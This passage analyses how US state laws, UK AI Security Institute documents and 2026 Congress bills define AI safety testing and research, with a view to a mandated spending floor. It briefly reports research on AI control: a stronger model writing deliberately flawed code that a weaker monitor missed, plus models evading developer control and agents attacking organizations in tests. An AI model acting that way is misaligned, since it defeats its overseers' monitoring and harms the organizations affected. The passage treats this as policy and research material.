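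The amending bill is a safer guide. New York's official code, as published in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), matches the bill's wording on the power to make rules, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* matches it on how much detail developers must publish. Summaries of the new text need some care too. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds a condition to evading control, one of the three model behaviors in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the bill puts that condition in the separate definition of a critical safety incident.

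### Testing in the repealed text

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the version that passed in June. That version's central term was "critical harm", which the vetoed California bill SB 1047 had also used. A critical harm was death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least one billion dollars of damage to rights in money or property. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, so the 200 unconnected frauds that fall outside California's definition might have counted.

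Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe in detail a testing procedure for evaluating whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The procedure also had to cover whether any of the following could happen in a way that increased the risk:

- someone misuses the model;
- someone modifies it;
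- someone runs it with more computing power;
- it evades the control of its developer or user;
- someone combines it with other software;
- someone uses it to create another frontier model.

The developer also had to record its specific tests and their results, when reasonably possible, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure. It had to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. The developer had to implement the protocol as well as write it.

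The text described safety testing by the questions that testing had to answer, which is a good way to exclude ordinary quality checks. For example, checking whether a programming assistant writes slow code has no obvious bearing on mass casualties, though it would count as red-teaming under the 2023 executive order. The description was not quite a definition, since the text did not define "test" or set a minimum number of tests.

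The record-keeping duty would also have made testing easier to measure. Suppose a developer gives a model 500 hacking tasks, lets it try each one 20 times and uses 0.05 chip-hours per attempt. Anyone repeating the test would need to know the number of tasks, the number of attempts and enough about the setup to estimate the chip-hours per attempt. An auditor could use the same information to calculate that the test used about 500 chip-hours. The record would not necessarily show how long the staff took to design the tasks or how many earlier versions they threw away.

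The clause would still have been too narrow a basis for a research floor. It covered tests of a particular frontier model, so most safety research would not have counted. It also still overlapped somewhat with capability work, since a developer that tests what a model can do with more computing power also learns how to improve the product.

### The governor's objection

Hochul objected in her approval message that the June bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She wanted developers to publish frameworks with standardized criteria.

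Her objection was fair to parts of the bill. The bill prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm and required "appropriate safeguards", but it did not explain how to judge either. A company could test carefully, release its model and then face a penalty of up to $10 million because the attorney general took a different view of what was reasonable. The objection is much less convincing against the testing clause, which was among the more specific parts of the bill. The replacement does not use the word "testing". It refers to "assessments" and lets the developer decide what they contain.

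Specificity was probably not the only reason for the change. Berman and Oberfield report that technology companies lobbied hard and that Hochul pushed for much lower penalties. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter from May 2025, had attacked mandatory testing protocols and audits as an obstacle to innovation. According to City & State New York (2025), Hochul's opening proposal in the negotiations was a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, while California allows 15 days.

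### An early attempt to count compute

The first draft, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), came closer to what a floor would require than either version Hochul signed. It required a yearly independent audit. With each audit report, the developer had to send the attorney general the total compute cost of training its frontier models.

| | First draft, March 2025 | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
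|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Must come from a single incident | No | No | Yes |
| Developer must describe its testing procedure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records that let others repeat the tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Report of training compute cost | Yearly | None | None |
| Highest penalty for a first violation | 5% of training compute cost | $10 million | $1 million |

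The compute report was meant to set fines, since the highest penalty was a percentage of the reported figure. For a developer that had spent $2 billion on training, 5 percent would have been $100 million. The next draft, also published by the New York State Senate, replaced the percentage with fixed amounts and dropped the report, which the state no longer needed to set fines. That draft kept the audit requirement, which was removed before the June vote.

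The drafters had nevertheless solved a small problem with a floor, which is how to price compute when some companies rent chips and others own them. They valued it at average US market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so two companies that did the same amount of training at the same time would have reported roughly the same cost, whatever they had paid.

The March draft counted compute "used in training a model", but the June text counted only the "final training run". Suppose a developer spends $300 million on the final run, $700 million on experiments and abandoned runs, and $50 million on safety research. The safety spending equals 5 percent of the first two amounts combined, but almost 17 percent of the cost of the final run. The narrower figure was adequate for deciding which models were large enough to regulate, but a minimum for safety spending set as a percentage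 of it would leave out most of this company's research.

### What New York adds to California's text

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's rules on frontier AI frameworks, but it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten subjects, while California requires a description of the developer's approach. The Act does not define "detail", but the requirement gives the state a reason to reject a framework that says only that the developer will carry out "rigorous evaluations". It might also support a request for the number of people who carry out those evaluations, although staffing is not one of the ten subjects. A developer could try to redact such figures as trade secrets, but it would have to justify the redaction where possible and keep the unredacted version for five years.

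The Act also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities "to the extent" that they are engaged in academic research on AI models. The June text had a similar exemption that was not limited to New York institutions. A university that trained a frontier model for research and then sold access to it would presumably be exempt for the first activity and covered for the second. A floor would have to divide a company's work in a similar way. But the exemption depends on who does the research, and the Act does not define "academic research". A professor qualifies whether the research makes a model better at hacking or easier to control, while a company's safety team does not qualify whatever it studies.

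*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) prohibits large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in New York unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the cost of a new oversight office. This shows that a legislature was willing to make AI developers pay for a safety purpose, though the fee funds regulation, not research.

The shares are "pro rata", but the Act does not specify what they are proportional to. If ten developers split an annual office cost of $10 million equally, each would pay $1 million. If the shares depended on revenue or compute, the office would first have to collect those figures, and a later statute could use them to set a minimum requirement as a percentage of revenue or compute.

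### Whether the office could define safety research

The office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November, DIGIT had opened registration for developers, and the attorney general had set up a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

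Section 1429 authorizes the office to adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California, where the responsible agency has no such general power. The section also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency in line with the Act's purpose. Its non-exhaustive examples are providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

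A rule that made developers spend a minimum share on safety research would almost certainly exceed the rulemaking power under the Act, because the Act doesn't require any research for the rule to implement. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules that a state health council had adopted under a broad general power, holding that the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. Choosing a percentage for every AI developer looks like the same kind of policy choice.

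A reporting rule would stand a better chance. The office could ask each large developer how many people, dollars and chip-hours it used to assess and mitigate catastrophic risk. To make the answers comparable, the office would have to define which work belongs in each category, and the definition could include research. The legislature's findings offer some support for such a rule. In them, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" and expects developers to take care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. It is hard to judge whether developers meet that standard without knowing how much effort they make.

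Developers could reasonably object that none of the three examples in section 1429 concerns resources, that "may consider" is weaker than "may require", and that the legislature dropped an explicit report on compute cost from an earlier draft. The office could probably defend a rule limited to work under a developer's own framework. It would have more trouble defending one that covered research on small models or on systems nobody has built yet, because the Act is about how developers handle risks from their frontier models.

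So the office could perhaps define qualifying research in order to count it, but only the legislature could require a minimum amount. The office can ask for a minimum in the yearly report it must publish from 1 January 2028, because that report may recommend changes to the Act.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. (Levi and colleagues date the signing to 6 July, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) to 7 July.) Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand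 as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay as time to build the necessary auditing expertise.

Each year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the Act and to assess its internal controls for compliance. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

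The auditor checks whether a developer has met its legal duties, none of which concerns how much staff, money or compute it devotes to safety, so an auditor could give a clean report without looking at those figures. However, developers must comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promised in its framework to devote 10 percent of its research compute to safety, the auditor would have to check that it did. Few developers are likely to make such a promise when the law does not require it.

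If Illinois enacted a floor, the same auditors could confirm from server logs how many chip-hours a job used, but they would have no agreed rule for deciding whether the job counted as safety research. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where it covers matters such as how to gather evidence and stay independent. Financial auditors also rely on accounting principles, which determine, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. Nobody has written equivalent principles for safety research.

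The conclusion that a developer has "substantially complied" would also cause problems in a statute that sets a numerical floor. It suits a law with many procedural duties, where filing one report two days late should not make a developer noncompliant for the whole year. But under a 5 percent floor, a company that reached 4.8 percent might claim substantial compliance, and an auditor might agree. A floor statute would need to specify how large a shortfall it tolerates.

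These problems come from what the Act requires auditors to check. The audit itself would be useful in a minimum standard because it would give technically competent outsiders a regular reason to examine a developer's controls. Illinois has also tried to protect its audit requirement from weaker federal rules. All three states may let developers meet an equivalent federal standard in place of some state duties, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois will accept one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as its own.

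### One text in three states

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard. That is probably right for a company planning its compliance work, since it can use the same assessment of catastrophic risk in all three states. Another legislature could also use the term "catastrophic risk", which the industry already knows.

The three states' agreement is much weaker evidence that the definition is good. Hochul began with California's text, and New York's legislative findings even list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, as California's do. Illinois lawmakers describe their law as modeled on the other two (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The New York legislature's own earlier draft set a different casualty threshold and did not require a single incident. That draft borrowed a good deal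 from SB 1047, but it suggests that three states working separately would not all have arrived at the same definition.

Only California's law is in force so far, and no court appears to have interpreted the definition. New York and Illinois kept the terms that California left open, such as "foreseeable" and "material". A California court's reading of those terms would not bind judges in the other two states, so identical words could come to mean different things. Each legislature can also amend its own law. A floor statute that cited all three definitions might then have three different scopes.

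The laws' sponsors do not consider them sufficient. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026) urged AI companies to agree on an externally verified limit on the pace of development until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems. To verify this, outsiders would need a way to distinguish work on alignment and safety from work on capabilities, and none of the three laws provides one.

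## Documents of the UK AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. Its definitions of red-teaming, evaluation and safety research are in policy papers, research agendas and grant calls, most of which concern the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. These documents do not bind developers, but they describe safety research in much more detail than the American and European laws do. AISI also has to decide which research deserves public money.

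### What UK law covers

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's AI rules. The first is that the rules do not define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The government also has no statutory power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release, so AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. None of the ten gaps concerns how much developers spend on safety, so Parliament could fill them all without setting a minimum level of spending on safety research.

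No government bill on frontier AI appears to have reached Parliament in 2026. The nearest legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told the Commons that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The same day, the Cabinet Office said that the government might strengthen the bill to deal with loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", and would look at how to report near misses (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

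The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith's (2026) opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment as granting very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Smith is right, inspectors might one day use the power to check a developer's records, but neither article mentions a duty to do research.

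### Red-teaming in the October 2023 paper

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out three days before President Biden's executive order. It describes nine groups of practices that AI companies might include in their safety policies. The government said the document should not be read as "government policy that must be enacted".

The paper describes red-teaming as "observing an AI system from the perspective of an adversary" to understand how that adversary could compromise or misuse it. This definition requires an adversarial perspective, whereas the US order treated adversarial methods as usual but not required. A search for slow code in a programming assistant would therefore count as red-teaming under the US definition but not the British one. The British definition would also exclude a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to an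 honest user, which is a more serious omission. The paper treats that kind of test as a model evaluation, a separate method that can produce "quantitative, easily replicable measurements" of a model's traits.

The same paper defines safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The executive order, the EU code and California's SB 53 do not define the term. The paper's definition sets no threshold of severity, so it covers both a defense against engineered pandemics and a filter that stops a chatbot from swearing at customers. A spending floor based on this definition could count a large part of what a company spends on its legal and customer service departments.

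### Ten areas of research

The most useful part of the paper for a drafter is a list of research "to advance AI safety". Each of its ten entries has a short description of what the research should improve:

- interpretability, or understanding how a system works inside;
- evaluation;
- robustness, for example against attacks;
- reliability and controllability, which the paper also calls alignment;
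- bias and discrimination;
- privacy;
- hallucinations, or false statements by language models;
- cybersecurity;
- criminality;
- other societal harms.

The entry on evaluation covers "improving our ability to assess" a system's capabilities, limitations and safety-relevant features. Running an existing test does not improve that ability, so the wording separates research from routine testing better than any of the statutes do. Elsewhere, the paper encourages companies to develop and share new evaluation methods.

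Other entries have less clear limits. A developer would work on hallucinations even without any concern for safety, because customers dislike false answers. Reliability includes making a system follow its specifications more consistently, which describes much of the training that turns a raw model into a commercial chatbot. The last entry covers any harm not listed. This breadth caused no problems in a voluntary guide, because companies gained nothing by stretching the entries.

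The paper also encourages developers to publish their risk research unless publication would cause harm. This could help an auditor, because outside researchers would notice if a company counted improvements to its shopping assistant as safety research. But the exception is necessary for some of the most important work, such as finding new ways to extract instructions for a weapon.

### Evaluations and research in the founding paper

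The UK government launched AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: evaluating advanced systems, driving "foundational AI safety research" and helping governments, companies and researchers exchange information. The document states that AISI is not a regulator.

Evaluations are "thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties", which include its usefulness to attackers, its effects on society, the strength of its safeguards and its ability to escape human control. Foundational research is meant to improve understanding of the risks and produce technical tools for governing AI. The paper argues that this research should be a separate function because evaluations may have fundamental limits and governments need more than risk assessments.

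A floor statute could use that division to separate testing from research, but the two functions overlap. Research on "the science of evaluations" belongs to the research function, yet the evaluation function also covers open research questions about evaluations, and its work on safeguards extends to possible mitigations. If a team invents a test for deception and runs it on a new model, the project fits both functions. AISI has little reason to care how the project is classified, but a company that could count only research would have a strong incentive to classify all of it as research.

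Unusually, AISI's research function also concentrates on work that academia and industry cannot or do not take forward. This is close to what a floor needs, since a floor is meant to bring about research that would not otherwise happen. But this criterion would have an odd effect in a legal definition for companies. If one developer responded to the floor by putting a thousand people on a neglected problem, the problem would no longer be neglected, and the work might stop counting.

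### The 2024 account of evaluations

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations, by which it means "assessing the capabilities of an advanced AI system using a range of different techniques". The techniques "could include, but are not limited to" four examples:

- automated question sets, which give a broad but shallow picture of a model's abilities;
- red-teaming by experts in fields such as biology or cybersecurity;
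- human uplift studies, which compare what bad actors could do with a model and with existing tools such as internet search;
- tests of AI agents, which can plan, use tools and act with some independence.

The description of red-teaming in these documents changed between October 2023 and February 2024. In October, red-teaming was an alternative to evaluation and required an adversary's point of view. By February, it was one kind of evaluation and meant "deploying a wide range of domain experts" to test a model's capabilities and break its safeguards. A biologist who checks how well a model answers laboratory questions meets the later description but probably not the earlier one. A program that attacks a model automatically may meet only the earlier one. If a statute adopted "the UK government's definition of red-teaming" without specifying which, a court would have to choose between them.

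The new definition of evaluation also looks narrower than AISI's own work. One of its early experiments tested whether a language model gave different career advice to teenagers from different backgrounds. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended a career as a diplomat 93 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the parents were less affluent. This measures a tendency, which people would not ordinarily call a capability. A strict auditor could therefore decide that the study, which AISI published as an example of its evaluations, is not an evaluation.

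AISI also presented work that most people would call research. In an experiment by its partner Redwood Research, a more capable model wrote code with deliberate weaknesses, and a less capable model looked for them but missed them about half the time. The experiment studied a method of oversight, much like the Superalignment team's experiments, yet AISI included it among examples of early work "in the evaluations field".

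AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for its tests. This is sensible for an examiner, but if a law referred to "evaluations of the kind conducted by AISI", developers could not look up exactly what those evaluations involve.

### How to evaluate safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) covers misuse safeguards, which are "technical interventions implemented by frontier AI developers" to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of models. Some of these safeguards work inside the system, others prevent dangerous users from accessing it, and maintenance safeguards keep both kinds effective over time. The document does not cover protection against theft of the model.

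AISI recommends that developers assess their safeguards in five steps. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and which attackers it has in mind. For example, the rule "users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. The developer then describes the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why. Red-teaming can supply some of the evidence, as can fixed sets of test questions and automated attacks.

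This approach is most useful for accounting because it separates a safeguard from its evaluation. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chip-hours to run a filter on customers' conversations, 300 to attack the filter before release and 100 to attack it again six months later. Only the 400 hours spent attacking the filter are evaluation. A floor that counted "safeguards" would include all 50,400. OpenAI's compute-intensive monitoring system would create the same problem under the EU code. But the 400 hours are still testing, and the five steps do not require the developer to invent a better filter.

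### From Safety to Security

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the government announced a stronger focus on security risks, including those that affect national security. AISI's new agenda, *Our Research Agenda*, followed on 6 May and covers different topics from the founding paper.

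| Topic | Founding paper, November 2023 | Agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Evaluation priority | No research area |
| Privacy harms | Evaluation priority | No research area |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Evaluation priority | Research area |
| Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry | Evaluation priority | Research areas |
| Crime in general | Mainly cybercrime | Research area of its own |
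| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Not mentioned | Under exploration |
| Dependence on AI and disruption to jobs | Not an evaluation priority | Part of a new area, societal resilience |
| Loss of control | Evaluation priority | Evaluations, plus teams for control and alignment |

The agenda gives much more space than the founding paper did to research on whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended, although the word "security" might suggest a retreat from it. Coverage fell most clearly for bias and privacy, which were both on the government's list of ten research areas in 2023.

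If a statute relied on AISI's definitions, a change like this could determine whether a company complied. For example, a law might require developers to use at least 5 percent of their research compute on the topics AISI lists. A developer that used 3 percent on bias and privacy and 4 percent on loss of control would reach 7 percent if the law counted the topics in the founding paper. If the law counted those in the latest agenda, the developer would have fallen to 4 percent in May 2025 without changing any of its projects.

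A legislature could avoid this by citing the version in force on a particular date. Companies would then know what counted, but new dangers would stay off the list until lawmakers amended it. A reference that updates automatically would cover new dangers as soon as AISI added them, but it would also let AISI's research managers change the legal duties of companies, possibly in another country. AISI describes the agenda as a "snapshot in time" and uses it to recruit staff and attract collaborators. It did not write the agenda to set legal duties. The agenda also leaves out details of AISI's work on dual-use science, and AISI acknowledges that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives.

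A legal definition that automatically refers to the AI Security Institute's "latest" research agenda may also be less up to date than its drafter expects. *Updates on AISI's work*, which lists posts up to late October 2026, shows no research agenda after the one from May 2025. That agenda predates attacks by AI agents on real organizations during tests, including tests by AISI.

### Risks and solutions

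The agenda divides AISI's work into research on risks and research on solutions. The research on risks covers the dangers in the table and better ways of measuring them. The research on solutions has three parts. Safeguard analysis is the study of defenses against misuse and outside attack. Control is the use of monitoring and restrictions to prevent a model from doing harm even if it tries to. Alignment is the search for ways to "prevent AI systems from attempting to cause harm".

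Some of the solutions research is very different from product testing. AISI's alignment researchers use complexity theory and game theory to look for proofs that a training process, once it has settled, will produce an honest model. They then test experimentally whether the theory applies to real systems. To find the gaps that future research has to fill, they also write "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* limits this research to work relevant to reducing risks from AI systems that are outside human control and "autonomously pursuing a course of action which could lead to egregious harm".

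That sentence is among the best short definitions of safety research in the official material. It specifies an activity and a danger, and it covers future systems as well as a company's current models. But "relevant" is too broad for a statute, which would need to require a closer connection between the project and the risk. Better computer chips, for example, are relevant to nearly all AI research.

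The research on risks raises the same problem as elicitation under the EU code. One AISI team works on getting the best possible performance from models before testing them. By May 2025 the team's agent ranked first on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and third among general agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. AISI can classify this work by its purpose because it has no product to sell. An auditor inside a company that sells coding tools would see the same prompts, tools and training runs, but would have to rely on the company's explanation of why they existed.

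### The Alignment Project

AISI also chooses outside research to support. Its largest program for this is the Alignment Project, which awards grants. The first 60 projects were announced in February 2026, when new partners brought total funding to £27 million. That is an average of at most £450,000 per project, since AISI may have kept some of the money for later rounds.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes the purpose as developing "mitigations to safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". A project is in scope if it addresses one of two questions. The first, which corresponds to control, is how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even if they try to. The second, which corresponds to alignment, is how to "design AI systems which do not attempt to carry out such actions".

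The program arranges its research areas by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that a mathematician or a psychologist can find a suitable problem without first learning the field's vocabulary. Applicants can also take ideas from lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Redwood Research, or propose something else, provided that the work addresses either of the program's two questions.

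Some invented projects show where this test works well and where it does not.

| Invented project | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Build a monitor that catches sabotage by a stronger model | Yes | Answers the first question |
| Find training methods that keep a model honest | Yes | Answers the second question |
| Run an existing deception test on next month's model | Probably not | Develops no mitigation |
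| Measure how much a model helps human hackers | Probably not | The danger comes from the user |
| Reduce racial bias in a hiring chatbot | Probably not | Little connection with collective security |
| Make a coding agent follow instructions more exactly | Arguable | May prevent harmful actions, and improves the product |

The test excludes routine checks and most ordinary product work while leaving room for new ideas. It is also narrow enough that research on defending against human hackers or bioterrorists would usually fall outside it, even though AISI does such research itself. It does not settle the last row, where most of a commercial laboratory's money would probably be.

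Grant reviewers can tolerate that uncertainty because applicants compete for a fixed sum. If a proposal looks like product development with a paragraph about safety added, reviewers can fund a stronger one without ruling on whether the first was safety research. They also decide before the work begins. An auditor under a floor would have to decide afterward, project by project, with no rival proposals for comparison, and counting one more of a company's projects would take nothing away from anyone else.

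The stakes and scale would also differ. A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but a developer whose project is rejected might have broken the law and would hire lawyers. If a spending floor required one large company to spend £450 million a year, that would be enough for 1,000 projects of the average size above, compared with the 60 in the Alignment Project's first round.

AISI's grant program on systemic AI safety had a different scope. It opened in October 2024 to researchers from academia, industry and civil society and offered up to £200,000 per project. AISI announced 20 recipients in April 2025. AISI has therefore used at least two definitions of the research it wants to fund, each suited to a particular program, and a legislature that borrowed one would need to know why AISI chose it.

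### Seoul and the international documents

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the UK and South Korea also obtained voluntary promises from AI companies, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and to assign sufficient resources to the work. The word "sufficient" has the same weakness as "appropriate" in the EU code.

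METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts sixteen companies that made the commitments in Seoul and four that joined later. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that every policy in its original August 2024 study used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons or to automate AI research. Work to check whether a model has reached such a threshold is easier to identify than work to reduce "catastrophic risk", though it would still be mostly testing.

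The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and for which AISI was to provide the secretariat, is a weaker candidate for incorporation by reference. Under its founding paper, the report was to summarize existing research and avoid recommending policies, so its terms reflect how researchers speak and were not drafted to settle disputes. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", which means combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. This is a good description of how to protect a model, but as an accounting category it would group research on safer training with the daily cost of monitoring customers.

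A newer possibility is the international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The AI Security Institute (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance on best practice in July. A legislature might prefer guidance agreed by several governments to one foreign institute's agenda. But the network works on measurement and evaluation, so its guidance is more likely to help define good testing than to identify research.

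### The UK documents under the five tests

The British documents meet the first two tests better than the laws do. Red-teaming, evaluation, control and alignment are activities, and the research agenda covers theoretical work and future systems as well as tests of current models. A floor based only on the agenda's solutions research would also exclude most routine testing, though AISI's solutions teams do use red-teaming.

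Separating safety work from capability work is harder. The 2023 list includes hallucinations and reliability, and the 2025 agenda includes work on drawing out a model's best performance. Removing these topics would separate the two more clearly but would also exclude some real safety research.

The documents give no rule for recording the staff, money or compute a project uses. Two of AISI's recent technical posts show why a simple count of compute would be misleading. One found that AI agents show greater abilities when evaluators let them use more compute. A company short of a compute quota could therefore rerun its existing tests with ten times the compute and cite this finding as justification. The other post introduced a tool that stops an evaluation once the result is precise enough. If companies had to meet a minimum for evaluation compute, a company that used this tool would get less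 credit because it used less compute.

The documents offer little protection against relabeling because none was needed. The Alignment Project is the exception, but much of its protection comes from competition for a fixed budget, which a definition alone cannot reproduce.

A legislature could give the British wording legal force by copying it into a statute. California's definition of catastrophic risk already has legal force, but it would need much more detail before anyone could use it to count research. The British wording's lack of legal force is therefore a less serious drawback than the fact that nobody has had to defend it against a company with money at stake. Its drafters could write "not limited to" and "other societal harms" without worrying about the consequences, but a floor would give companies a reason to test the limits of every such phrase.

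## Frontier AI bills before the US Congress

A member of Congress would probably add a national research floor to a larger bill on frontier AI rather than introduce it as a separate bill. The larger bill's definitions would apply to the floor, because a bill usually has one list of definitions for all its sections. Five proposals from 2026 could plausibly include such a clause. None of them was law on 4 December 2026.

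Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the first, the Great American AI Act, was released in early June. Its sponsors were Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It was a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft is 269 pages long and covers the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier AI.

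On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the frontier AI part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill. She is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new version, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

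Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, unveiled the Secure AI Act in July. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in a news release on 3 December.

All five bills will lapse if they are not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which would give them a chance to change their definitions. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on the text in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara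 Jacobs, 2026).

### The proposals compared

The July and revised versions of the FRONTIER Act have separate rows because they treat state law differently.

| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Risk term or standard | Who examines the models or the developer | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Frontier developers above a revenue threshold | Catastrophic risk | Licensed private organizations | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
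| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Catastrophic risk | Yearly auditors; licensed private organizations for the largest developers | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | No binding federal safety standards | Licensed private organizations | Keeps stronger state laws |
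| Secure AI Act | Models that do dangerous tasks well, or could after modification | Serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety | National Security Agency | No override reported |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier models, before internal or outside use | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | Government approval | Private verification organizations | Keeps stronger state laws |

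None of the five bills appears to require developers to do safety research. The Great American AI Act comes closest to funding such research, but with public money. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes one section of the bill that would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and another section on a national resource for AI research.

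The proposals also differ in who pays for testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators test the model, so the developer may spend little on testing. A developer that hires a private organization to examine its safety work, as under the FRONTIER Act, records the fee in its accounts. A minimum research spending requirement that counted "testing costs" would therefore give a company more credit under the FRONTIER Act than under the SAFE AI Act for a similar amount of scrutiny.

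### Risk and assessment in the FRONTIER Act

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines 22 terms, but not evaluation, testing, red-teaming or research. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows California's, including the thresholds and the requirement of a single incident.

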